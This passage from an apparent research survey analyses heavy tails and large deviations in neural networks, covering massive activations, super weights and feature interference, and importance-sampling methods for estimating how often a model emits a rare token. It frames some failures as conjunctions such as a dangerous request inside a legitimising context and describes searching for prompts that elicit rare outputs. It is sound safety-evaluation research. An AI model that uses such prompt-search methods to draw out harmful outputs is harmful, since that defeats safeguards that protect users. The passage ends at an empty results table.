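Frisch and Sornette (1997) derived the general rule in *Extreme deviations and applications*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the logarithm of each factor has a sufficiently light tail, an extreme sum comes from terms of nearly equal size, which they call "democratic localization". The density of a product of $n$ factors at $x$ then falls roughly like $[p(x^{1/n})]^n$, where $p$ is the density of each factor. For normal factors this is $e^{-\frac{n}{2}x^{2/n}}$, so the tail is Gaussian for one factor, exponential for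 two, and heavy for three or more. When the factors have different standard deviations, each deviates by the same number of its own standard deviations.

Whether an extreme product splits equally among its factors depends on their tails. The logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential, which is the boundary case where an equal split has no advantage. An extreme product of two Pareto factors may therefore come from two large factors or one enormous one.

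The sum of ten independent products, each of three standard normals, has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a total above 27 is more than eight standard deviations out. A Gaussian with the same standard deviation would exceed 27 about once in $10^{17}$ draws, but this sum does so a few times in a million. When it does, the largest product supplies roughly four-fifths of the total, and each of its three factors is near 3. About 8% of ordinary draws contain at least one factor this large among their 30, but three rarely fall in the same product. The event is therefore a single big jump if the products are the components, but a combination of moderate deviations across layers if the factors are.

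The weights in a trained network are constants, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change the type of tail. The argument therefore applies only where a network multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input. For example, an attention head computes how much one position should draw on another by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the text.

### Tails that grow heavier with depth

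The same effect appears in whole networks when the weights are random. A Bayesian neural network starts with a chosen distribution over its weights, the prior, which data then update to the posterior. In *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018) studied the prior with a fixed input and every weight drawn independently from a normal distribution. They assumed an activation function that grows linearly in at least one direction, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Apart from scale factors, the tail of a unit in layer $\ell$ is then at most of order $e^{-x^{2/\ell}}$, and the exponent $2/\ell$ cannot be increased. The bound is Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second and heavier than exponential from the third onwards. With a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, the units are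 bounded and the effect disappears. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates the result with a simulated network of 100 layers, in which the deeper units had heavier tails.

Proving that a tail is heavy requires a lower bound. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, added one with the same exponent as the upper bound, for ReLU networks of any finite width. Their proof uses two rules. A sum of variables with tails of the form $e^{-x^\beta}$ has the smallest $\beta$ among them, provided that they do not systematically cancel. Multiplying independent symmetric variables adds their values of $1/\beta$. Each layer multiplies its inputs by new independent normal weights, for which $1/\beta = 1/2$, and sums the results, so after $\ell$ layers $1/\beta = \ell/2$ and $\beta = 2/\ell$. Width does not affect the exponent,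 because adding more terms with the same $\beta$ leaves it unchanged. In a simulation with four layers of four units and a million random draws, the estimated exponents looked close to the predicted 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, but the comparison was only by eye.

A heavy-tailed output does not mean that one path through the network dominates. Take a linear network with two hidden layers of $H$ neurons each. Its output is a sum over $H^2$ paths:

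$$\sum_{i,j} w_j W_{ji} h_i,$$

where $h_i$ are the first layer's activations, $W_{ji}$ the weights between the layers and $w_j$ the output weights, all standard normal. Unlike the ten independent products, these paths share factors. The cheapest way to reach a large output $x$ is for the vector $h$ to have length $x^{1/3}$, for $W$ to stretch it by another $x^{1/3}$, and for $w$ to have length $x^{1/3}$ and point the same way as the result. The total cost is $\frac{3}{2}x^{2/3}$, the same as for three single numbers.

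Normally distributed weights have no preferred direction, so these vectors are typically spread over many neurons. In a wide network, each path then contributes a tiny share of the output. The tail is as heavy as the triple product's, but the excess is a conspiracy that combines deviations across layers and across the neurons within each layer. Foss and Richards's warning about shared random factors applies here because one long vector $h$ enlarges many paths at once.

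### Large-deviation theorems for wide networks

Several theorems from 2026 describe this kind of event exactly in the limit of very wide networks. The most general one for fully connected networks is in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026). The weights are drawn from normal distributions whose variance is one divided by the width of the previous layer. The number of neurons per hidden layer, $n$, grows while the depth and the input and output dimensions stay fixed. The theorem covers activation functions with bounded slope, including ReLU, and applies to the network's outputs on all inputs in a bounded region at once.

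For a single input and a single output, the result is

$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{\text{output}}{\sqrt{n}} \approx y\right) \approx e^{-nI(y)},$$

where $I$ is a rate function like the one in Cramér's theorem. The output has an ordinary size that does not depend on $n$, so dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ means that the theorem concerns outputs about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger than usual.

The rate function has one term per layer. Let $q_\ell$ be the average squared activation in hidden layer $\ell$. Given $q_{\ell-1}$, the inputs to the neurons of the next layer are independent normals with variance $q_{\ell-1}$. That makes $q_\ell$ an average of $n$ independent terms, and Cramér's theorem gives the rate $J(q_\ell \mid q_{\ell-1})$ at which an unusual value becomes improbable. With $L$ hidden layers of equal width,

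$$I(y) = \min_{q_1,\dots,q_L}\left\{\frac{y^2}{2q_L} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} J(q_\ell \mid q_{\ell-1})\right\},$$

where the input fixes $q_0$. The minimum picks the most probable way for unusual activations to build up from layer to layer and produce the output $y$.

*Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) works out the case of linear activations. For large $y$, the rate grows like $|y|$ with one hidden layer and like $|y|^{2/(L+1)}$ with $L$ hidden layers. With two hidden layers and typical squared activations of 1, the minimisation gives $\frac{3}{2}|y|^{2/3}$, the same expression as for three normal factors. The two hidden layers and the output weights each contribute a third of this rate. Within each hidden layer, the exponential tilting behind Cramér's theorem shifts the distribution of all $n$ neurons in the same way, so the deviation is spread over all of them.

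The wider the network, the farther out the heavier tail begins. In a linear network with one hidden layer of width 100, an output six standard deviations from its mean has $y = 0.6$ and $nI(y) = 15.7$, compared with 18 for a Gaussian. The output is therefore about ten times as probable as it would be under a Gaussian. At a width of 10,000, it is only 3% more probable.

Papagiannouli's group also compared the theory with simulated ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 32, 64, 128 or 256 neurons. The measured tail probabilities came closer to the predicted rate as the width grew. The group drew ten million networks at each width, so the simulation could not measure probabilities much below $10^{-7}$. That limit corresponds to a rate of about 0.5 at width 32 and 0.06 at width 256, so at the larger widths the comparison covers only the part of the tail nearest the centre.

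Two of the 2026 papers extend the theory to networks conditioned on data. Papagiannouli and colleagues show that, up to a constant, the posterior rate function is the prior rate function plus the squared error on the training examples. They multiply the error by $n$ in the posterior so that the data still affect it as the network widens. Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026), in *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove results for the prior and posterior of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. Their results apply as the number of channels (features computed at each position) grows.

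All these theorems concern randomly initialised or Bayesian neural networks, not ordinary trained ones. They give the probability that a random choice of weights produces an extreme output on given inputs, but a deployed language model has fixed weights. Macci and colleagues describe large deviations during training as a largely open problem and leave attention-based networks to future work.

### The cap from normalisation

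LayerNorm fixes a vector's length, which limits how large any one component can be. Before the learned weights and offsets are applied, the squares of a vector's $d$ normalised entries add up to $d$, so no entry and no projection onto a unit direction can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. This limit is 22.6 for the 512-entry vectors in Wu and Hilton's models and 64 for vectors with 4,096 entries.

The cap takes effect gradually. Suppose that 511 of 512 entries have ordinary values with a variance of 1 and the remaining one jumps to $J$. The normalised value is about

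$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{1 + J^2/512}}.$$

A jump of 10 becomes 9.1, one of 20 becomes 15, and one of 50 becomes 20.6. A heavy tail in the raw activations therefore stays almost unchanged up to about 10 and flattens out near a cap of 22.6. The formulas for a single big jump can hold only above the condensation transition and well below the cap. In Smith's 201-term example, the transition came at about eight standard deviations. A transition at that level would leave only a narrow range in a vector of 512 entries.

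Vladimirova and colleagues (2018) say that normalisation does not influence tail behaviour because it consists of elementary operations that preserve the tail. This is true of shifting and rescaling by fixed numbers, as batch normalisation does after training. It can't be true of LayerNorm's exact output, which is bounded because LayerNorm divides by a number computed from the same vector, and that number grows with any extreme entry. Frisch and Sornette exclude bounded variables from their theory because such variables have no extreme deviations.

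Some tails steepen without a hard limit. *Multiplicative processes and power laws* discusses a model by Takayasu and colleagues in which random multipliers give a quantity a power-law tail. When the multiplier drops below 1 above a threshold, the tail beyond the threshold falls like $e^{-x^\beta}$ with $\beta < 1$, which is faster than a power law but slow enough that the tail is still heavy.

Normalisation also limits which components can cause a failure alone. Suppose the margin weights all 4,096 entries of the normalised vector equally, apart from sign. A single entry at the cap of 64 would then move the margin by only one ordinary standard deviation. Moving $k$ entries can shift it by at most $\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations, so a failure six standard deviations out needs at least 36 entries. A single feature whose direction matches the margin's weights could still cause such a failure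 alone, because it changes all the entries together.

A large jump in one entry also shrinks the others through normalisation. If one of 512 entries jumps to 50, the others fall to about 41% of their former values. If those entries held the margin at −10, they now hold it at about −4, even when the jump does not favour the unwanted token. Shrinking cannot turn a negative sum positive, but it reduces how much the remaining components have to add to do so.

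### Failures that need two things at once

Some failures need two conditions together, such as a request for dangerous information and a context that makes the request look legitimate. In such a conjunction, a large value of one term can't make up for a small value of the other, as it could in a sum. A ReLU neuron can compute the conjunction as $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if their condition is present and 0 otherwise, so the neuron is active only when both conditions are present. Experiments on small transformers have measured such interactions between tokens.

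The type of tail affects how much rarer a conjunction is than a large sum. For two independent standard normals, the probability that both exceed 3 is $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, and the probability that their sum exceeds 6 is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, only six times larger. The probabilities are this close because a large Gaussian sum usually comes from two terms of similar size. For two independent Pareto variables with $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-3}$, the probability that both exceed 10 is $10^{-6}$, and the probability that their sum exceeds 20 is about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, roughly 300 times larger, because one term usually makes up nearly all of a large sum. Treating a conjunction as a sum therefore causes a much larger error when the tails are heavy.

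The largest-term share isn't well defined for a conjunction. Suppose the margin is $10ab - 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if a condition is present and 0 if it isn't. With both conditions present the margin is 5, and removing either one lowers it to −5. By that test each condition is responsible for the whole rise of 10, and the two shares add up to 200%. The result also depends on the test prompts. The first condition looks like a single big jump if every prompt already contains the second, but appears to have no effect if none of them do.

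One way to restore a sum is to count the pair as its own component, with the value $ab$. The failure is then a single big jump in that component. But a model with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, and a test set may contain very few of the dangerous ones.

The frequencies of the separate conditions do not determine how often they coincide. If each occurs in one prompt in 10,000 and they are independent, they occur together in one prompt in 100 million. If the second accompanies the first 10% of the time, they occur together in one prompt in 100,000. Without information about how the two are related, the probability of the failure could be anything from zero to one in 10,000.

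## Measured tails of activations and interference between features

Trained language models contain a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. These are evidence for heavy tails, and so for failures by a single big jump, only if they are rarely large. For example, a component that is usually near 0 and reaches 20 on one input in a million behaves like a heavy-tailed quantity. If a component is equally large on every input, it just has a large mean and adds nothing to the excess in a rare failure. Most published measurements are of large means.

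### Outlier dimensions

Large activations reduce the accuracy of quantization, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision to save memory. An 8-bit format has about 127 steps on each side of zero. If the scale must reach 60, each step is nearly 0.5, and many ordinary values round to zero. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) traced the resulting loss of accuracy to a few outlier dimensions of the activation vector. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions.

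A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six entries. At this size, outliers appeared in every layer and at about 75% of token positions, and almost every outlier entry was either always positive or always negative. An entry that is large and positive at three-quarters of all positions therefore has a large mean.

In smaller models the outliers appeared only in some layers for some texts, which is closer to being rarely large. However, a count of values above 6 doesn't show how quickly the probability falls beyond 6, so we can't use it to distinguish a light tail from a heavy one.

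Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600–1,000%. Setting seven random entries to zero raised it by about 0.1%.

### Massive activations

A massive activation is a single number at one entry and one token position. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define it as an activation that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output qualified. They always appeared in entries 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither entry was among the outlier dimensions that Sun and colleagues identified in this model.

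A histogram of all 40,000 numbers has an extremely long tail. If the numbers were Gaussian with the same median magnitude, the largest would be about 1.25. But the histogram mixes numbers from different places in the network, while the probability of failure over inputs depends on how much each number varies between inputs. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, it averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15.

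A standard deviation of 141 is small compared with 2,557, but it is more than 200 times that of an ordinary activation in the same layer, so it could dominate the variation of a sum. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and its average accuracy on five tasks went from 68.95% to 68.94%. When they set them to zero instead, the perplexity became infinite and the accuracy fell to 36.75%. The model's performance therefore depends on the mean of these activations and hardly at all on their variation, at least on ordinary text.

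Normalisation explains part of this. At the affected positions, two massive activations account for nearly all of the vector's length. After the model rescales the vector's 4,096 entries to a length of 64, the largest entry is about 55.1. If its raw value rises by one standard deviation and the other massive activation stays the same, the rescaled entry rises only to 55.9.

Neither the measurement nor the interventions cover rare inputs. A hundred texts are too few to show how an activation behaves on the kind of text that occurs once in 100,000, and one such text would barely change an average perplexity.

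### Single weights that a model depends on

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one weight out of billions can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. These super weights help produce the largest activations. A weight is the same for every input after training, so it has no tail over inputs. The experiment therefore shows that the model always depends on one component, not that a component occasionally takes an extreme value.

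A follow-up paper, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), supports this reading. The researchers ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and recorded which weights produced the largest activation spikes. Nine weights did so in every sample. Zeroing the super weights that Yu's group had published multiplied the model's perplexity by 3,663, and four other models collapsed similarly.

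Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed weights in five other models, choosing them by size alone, and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all language models depend on super weights, but choosing by size may have missed super weights in these five.

The distribution of weight sizes does not reveal such dependence either. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted a Weibull distribution to the middle 80% of the weight magnitudes in each matrix of 12 models. In the MLP matrices, the typical fitted shape parameter stayed within about 2% of its value for Gaussian weights, even though a few weights moved far into the tail during training. The fit excludes the largest 10% of magnitudes by design, so it does not measure how heavy the tail is.

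The closest measurement of how much the largest term contributes comes from work on compression. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one compression method raised the loss of Llama-2-7B by 0.067, and that a single column containing a super weight accounted for 0.020 of this, or 30%. However, this damage comes from a permanent change to the weights, so it is not a failure that occurs only on rare inputs.

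Zeroing a component removes both its mean and its variation, so a collapse after zeroing can't show which of them the model needs. Separating the two requires a comparison with replacing the component by its mean, which removes only the variation. Of the experiments above, only Sun's includes this comparison.

### How a massive activation could become a rare event

A massive activation would count as a jump if it appeared at a token that normally doesn't have one. This is possible in principle, because in LLaMA2-70B, number tokens such as "2" have massive activations only in certain contexts, such as dates.

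*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a token acquires a massive activation. One entry in the input to a particular MLP acts as a switch, and its position is fixed for each model. When its value is extreme enough in the right direction, the MLP's output approaches a quadratic function dominated by a few columns of weights, and these columns have the shape of a massive activation.

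If the switching entry had a Gaussian distribution across tokens, its square would have only an exponential tail, so this mechanism alone doesn't create a heavy tail. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to the normalisation and MLP weights of one layer, and finds that the affected token's properties hardly change across inputs.

Attempts to remove massive activations suggest that models need a constant of this kind. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit bias terms in the attention blocks, massive activations no longer formed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried a separate, protected channel for the model's answer. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the outlier formed again inside the new channel, in a fixed entry at the first token. Encouraging sparsity in that channel made the outlier larger.

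Most of these studies concern compression or ordinary accuracy, not harmful outputs. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing failures in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They found that as language models trained, massive activations rose closely in step with the models' accuracy under adversarial perturbations of the token embeddings. They argue that massive activations push the network's internal state away from the boundaries where its nonlinear functions change behaviour. Large activations therefore accompany fewer errors here, the opposite of what we would expect if failures came from one large deviation, although the evidence is a correlation.

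*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that some activation entries in small transformers have a variance across inputs orders of magnitude larger than that of the others. A large variance can make one component dominate even if every component is Gaussian, as in the weighted sums above. After rescaling to remove these differences, Parulekar and Liu still got better estimates with a heavier-tailed model of the activations than with a Gaussian one.

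### Interference from many weak overlaps

For features, a simple model allows us to calculate the tail. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of active features, $x = \sum_j a_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the unit-length direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its strength. The reading of a feature $i$ that is not active should be zero, but it is

$$d_i \cdot x = \sum_j a_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

This sum is the interference. If the directions are random in $m$ dimensions, each overlap $d_i \cdot d_j$ has mean 0 and variance $1/m$. With $k$ active features of strength 1, the interference has standard deviation $\sqrt{k/m}$. For 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.11.

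*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives a more general variance for a model that stores $r$ features:

$$\sigma^2 = k\,\overline{a^2}\,\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)},$$

where $k$ is now the average number of stored features that are active and $\overline{a^2}$ their average squared strength. If $r = m$, the directions can all be perpendicular and the interference vanishes. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the fraction is within 0.5% of $1/m$, so the simple formula is accurate enough.

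Suppose the network treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. This threshold is 4.5 standard deviations of interference, so if the interference is Gaussian, each inactive feature exceeds it with probability about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Among a million features, about three give a false reading on each input.

Exponential tilting shows how such a reading arises. The 50 overlaps average about 0.01 instead of 0, and about 37 of them are positive instead of the usual 25. The largest supplies only around 9% of the total, so the reading is a conspiracy of many small deviations. It exceeds the threshold by only about 0.02 on average. A neuron that subtracts 0.5 from the reading would therefore pass on about 0.02 for a typical false reading, compared with 0.5 for a feature that is truly active at strength 1.

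A single overlap of 0.5 would also be enough to cause a false reading, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap that much with probability around $10^{-258}$. A million features form about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs, and the largest overlap among them would be around 0.11. If the directions are random and the features equally strong, a false reading therefore requires at least five active features, and in practice most of the active features contribute to it.

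### Strong features and normalisation

Suppose instead that one of the 50 active features has strength 20 and the rest have strength 1. The strong feature supplies 400/449, or 89%, of the variance of the interference, and the standard deviation rises to 0.33. About one inactive feature in 15 then reads above 0.5, which makes about 65,000 false readings on a single input. The strong feature causes most of them, so if such strong activations are rare, a single large jump in one feature's strength produces thousands of failures together.

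With normalisation, the network misses an active feature instead of detecting many false ones. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that normalisation scales the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In this example the activation vector is three times as long as it is with 50 equal features, so normalisation divides every reading by three. The false readings fall back to about three per input, but a feature active at strength 1 now reads only about 0.33 and the network misses it.

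### A single large overlap is enough

Training chooses the features' directions, so their overlaps needn't look random. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a small network that compresses many features into fewer dimensions and recovers them with a ReLU. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the same network to study unwanted connections between features. When the features are active a quarter of the time, the trained network arranges them in pentagons, five to a plane. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, and the others overlap by −0.81. A reading above 0.5 then requires both of a feature's neighbours to be active, which gives 0.62. This failure takes exactly two jumps, like the events discussed earlier that need several large terms.

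When features are active only 0.1% of the time, Olah and colleagues find no regular geometry, but the interference weights seem to have an upper limit. If that limit is below 0.5, a single feature of strength 1 can't cause a false reading on its own.

These toy networks are very small, though. One of the main examples has only 20 dimensions, where about 1% of random pairs overlap by more than 0.5, so large overlaps are far more common there than in a language model.

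*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in real language models, the mean squared overlap between token directions in the output layer is about $1/m$, as it would be for random directions. But the few overlaps that matter can barely change the average. For example, if one feature among a million has an overlap of 0.5 with the feature being read, it raises the mean squared overlap for the feature being read by only 0.1%.

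If all features are active equally often, 50 at a time, that neighbour is active on one input in 20,000. When it is active, the other features push the reading above 0.5 about half the time, so the probability of a false reading arising this way is $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$. This is eight times the probability of a false reading from many small overlaps. The neighbour supplies about 85% of the reading in these cases. One unusual overlap in a million is therefore enough to change the most likely cause of a false reading from many small overlaps (a conspiracy) to one large overlap (a single big jump).

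Training should discourage such overlaps, because each false reading can raise the loss. This pressure is weak if the neighbour is rarely active in the training data, so large overlaps should survive mostly with features that were rare in training. Those features may become more common after deployment.

A measure that averages over data can overlook large overlaps between features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes weighting overlaps by how features are active together. For features that are either on or off, its measure is the cosine of the angle between their directions multiplied by the probability that both are active. If two features are never active together, the measure is zero, however much their directions overlap. This makes sense for judging how two active features disturb each other, but an inactive feature can be misread when only the feature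 it overlaps with is active.

### Features that occur together

The calculation also assumed that the 50 terms are independent. If every pair of terms had a correlation of 0.02, the standard deviation of the interference would rise from 0.11 to 0.155, because the small correlations add up over 1,225 pairs. The probability of a false reading would then rise from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to about $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$, a more than 200-fold increase.

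Variation in the number of active features has a similar effect. Suppose 99% of inputs activate 50 features and 1% activate 100. On the inputs with 100 active features, an inactive feature gives a false reading with probability $7 \times 10^{-4}$, and this 1% of inputs accounts for about 70% of all false readings. Each false reading still comes from many small overlaps, but these are more likely to add up to a false reading when more features are active.

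*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. When features are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that the interference helps, with an active feature raising the readings of the features that usually accompany it. According to the paper, this works less well on inputs whose feature correlations differ from those in the training data.

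That suggests another way for a rare failure to occur. Suppose ten features usually appear together with an eleventh, and each overlaps with it by 0.05. When the ten are active without the eleventh, they raise its reading by 0.5. Counted by feature, the error is the sum of ten small, equal contributions. But if one topic in the prompt activates all ten, they have a single cause, and treating them as independent would make the failure look far less likely than it is.

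Olah's group also trained a toy network on two sets of features that never occur together. The connections between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. A negative connection can hide a feature that is present, though it can't create a false reading. This failure would first appear on an unusual input that mixes the two sets.

### Interference in a trained language model

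Direct measurements exist for one very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so that its logits are exact sums. They expressed the MLP in terms of features and calculated about 331 million virtual weights, each measuring the direct effect of one token, position or feature on another part of the model.

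In one of their examples of an ordinary output, the model correctly predicts "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN". The logit is the sum of three contributions, one directly from the current token and its position, one from attention and one from the MLP. Each path gives its highest score to a different wrong token, and the MLP's top-scoring token would produce "ACETYLCHOLINATION". "E" is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three. The correct answer here comes from moderate contributions adding up, although a single example can't establish how common this is.

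The virtual weights from the token "IN" to the 4,096 possible next tokens are approximately Gaussian. Their median magnitude is about a third of the largest, whereas in a Gaussian sample of this size it would be less than a fifth, so their tail is no heavier than Gaussian. The largest weight is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is a large error, but other paths reliably outweigh it, so a large wrong component does not by itself cause a failure.

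The effects of the weights are far less even. Turner and colleagues measured each weight's average effect on the output probabilities and found a roughly lognormal, and therefore heavy-tailed, distribution that spans ten orders of magnitude. A wide spread is unsurprising for connections to a logit, because the effect is the squared weight times a factor that depends on how often the source is active and how plausible the target is at the time. But each value in the distribution is one connection's average over about 537 million tokens, so the distribution shows that a few connections matter much more than others on average without showing that any connection is occasionally extreme.

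Harmful connections are weaker on average. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one in the sample. This is some reassurance about ordinary text, but an average over a billion tokens gives little information about a connection that does damage on one token in ten billion. The study also plots how removing individual weights changes the loss in batches of 16,384 tokens. Averaging over a batch hides the extreme effect on a single token, which is needed to distinguish many small deviations from one large one.

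The components in this model are clearly dependent. One feature receives information about a token's position both directly and through attention, and these two inputs almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99 on average. Each input varies a great deal, but their sum is nearly constant. An estimate that treated the two as independent would greatly overstate how often the feature receives an extreme input.

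In a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had earlier found many virtual weights connecting pairs of features that were never active together across millions of tokens, and suspected that these were interference weights. Olah and colleagues think that studies of alignment can probably ignore such weights, but say that this claim needs serious scrutiny. The claim is harder to defend for rare failures, because a connection that never matters on ordinary text may matter on a prompt that activates both features.

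## Estimating the probability of a rare token

A researcher can estimate the probability of a token too rare to turn up in random testing by searching for prompts that produce it and correcting for the bias this introduces, or by extrapolating from the model's activations on ordinary prompts. Each method assumes something about how the rare output arises, so its successes and failures are indirect evidence about whether the output comes from many small deviations or one large one.

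### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution $q$ under which the rare event $A$ is common. Each input that causes the event then counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1, where $p$ is the original distribution:

$$\Pr_p(A) = E_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}_A(x)\right].$$

The identity holds for any $q$ that can produce every input in $A$ that $p$ can produce. The choice of $q$ only affects how many samples a good estimate takes.

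Exponential tilting can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The sum of 100 standard normal terms exceeds 60 with probability about $10^{-9}$, and ordinary sampling needs around 150 billion sums to estimate this with a relative standard error of 8%. Tilting gives every term a mean of 0.6, so half of all sums exceed 60, and a thousand tilted sums achieve the same precision. *Efficient Importance Sampling for Large Sums* (2021) cites another reason to tilt: among all distributions under which the event is no longer rare, the tilted one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

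A poor $q$ can give a badly wrong estimate that looks reliable. Suppose a token appears with probability $10^{-9}$ through many small effects and with probability $10^{-7}$ through one odd string. If $q$ almost never generates the string, nearly every run returns about $10^{-9}$, which is 100 times too low. These runs all miss the same prompts, so their estimates are similar and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

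### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton compared four estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. These models are tiny by current standards, but later work still uses the comparison as a baseline. They drew prompts of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions of random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, English words or pieces of Python code.

For each model and distribution, the study ran $2^{32}$ prompts (about 4.3 billion) to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. It then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, though two of the hexadecimal cases had fewer. Each estimator could use only about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls per estimate. With that budget, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, so the baseline was the best constant guess.

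They scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate, so being wrong by a given factor in the same direction gives the same loss at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. Underestimates give a larger loss than overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$, choosing the parameters for each distribution to minimise the loss. The published losses therefore measure how well the estimates track the true probabilities after this adjustment, not how accurate the raw estimates were.

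### Two ways to search for prompts

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each prompt token separately. At position $i$, it draws token $x_i$ with probability proportional to

$$p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ is a score for how much the token raises the target's logit and $T$ is a temperature. This is exponential tilting with strength $1/T$. The score comes from the gradient of the target's logit, averaged over sampled prompts. The scores and the sampling distribution depend on each other, so the algorithm refines them in alternation over 256 batches of 256 prompts.

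ITGIS assumes that the effects of tokens add up, but it doesn't require many tokens to contribute. It uses the gradient to score every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that never appeared in a sampled prompt. So if one unusual token could raise the target's logit far enough on its own, ITGIS could sample that token often and measure its effect, as long as the gradient at ordinary prompts predicts that effect. Because this prediction is linear, it may be badly wrong for a token that changes the computation drastically.

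Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead reweights whole prompts, giving each prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit on $x$. Sampling directly from this distribution is infeasible, so MHIS takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to their probability under this distribution. MHIS can find combinations of tokens that ITGIS misses. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same.

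If the target's logit were exactly a sum of separate token contributions, ITGIS and MHIS would sample from the same distribution at a given temperature. So if MHIS does better, that is a sign that tokens interact.

### Two ways to extrapolate from activations

Gaussian Logit Difference fits a Gaussian to nearly the same quantity as the margin and uses the fit to estimate the probability that this quantity reaches zero. The method assumes the simplest version of the conspiracy hypothesis, in which the margin is a sum of many small terms, so its mean and standard deviation should determine its tail.

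Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) assumes less. It records the vector just before the unembedding for 65,536 prompts and whitens these vectors, rescaling and rotating them so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. It then finds the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most probable vector that produces the token. QLD splits each recorded vector into a part $\mathbf{a}$ along the direction of this shortest vector and a remainder $\mathbf{b}$.

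The method then treats $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ as independent and combines every $\mathbf{a}$ with every $\mathbf{b}$. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the fraction of them that produce the target. For a given $\mathbf{b}$, the values of $\mathbf{a}$ that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the $\mathbf{a}$ values once and look up how many fall inside, without checking every pair.

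### What the losses show

The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows (lower is better).

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
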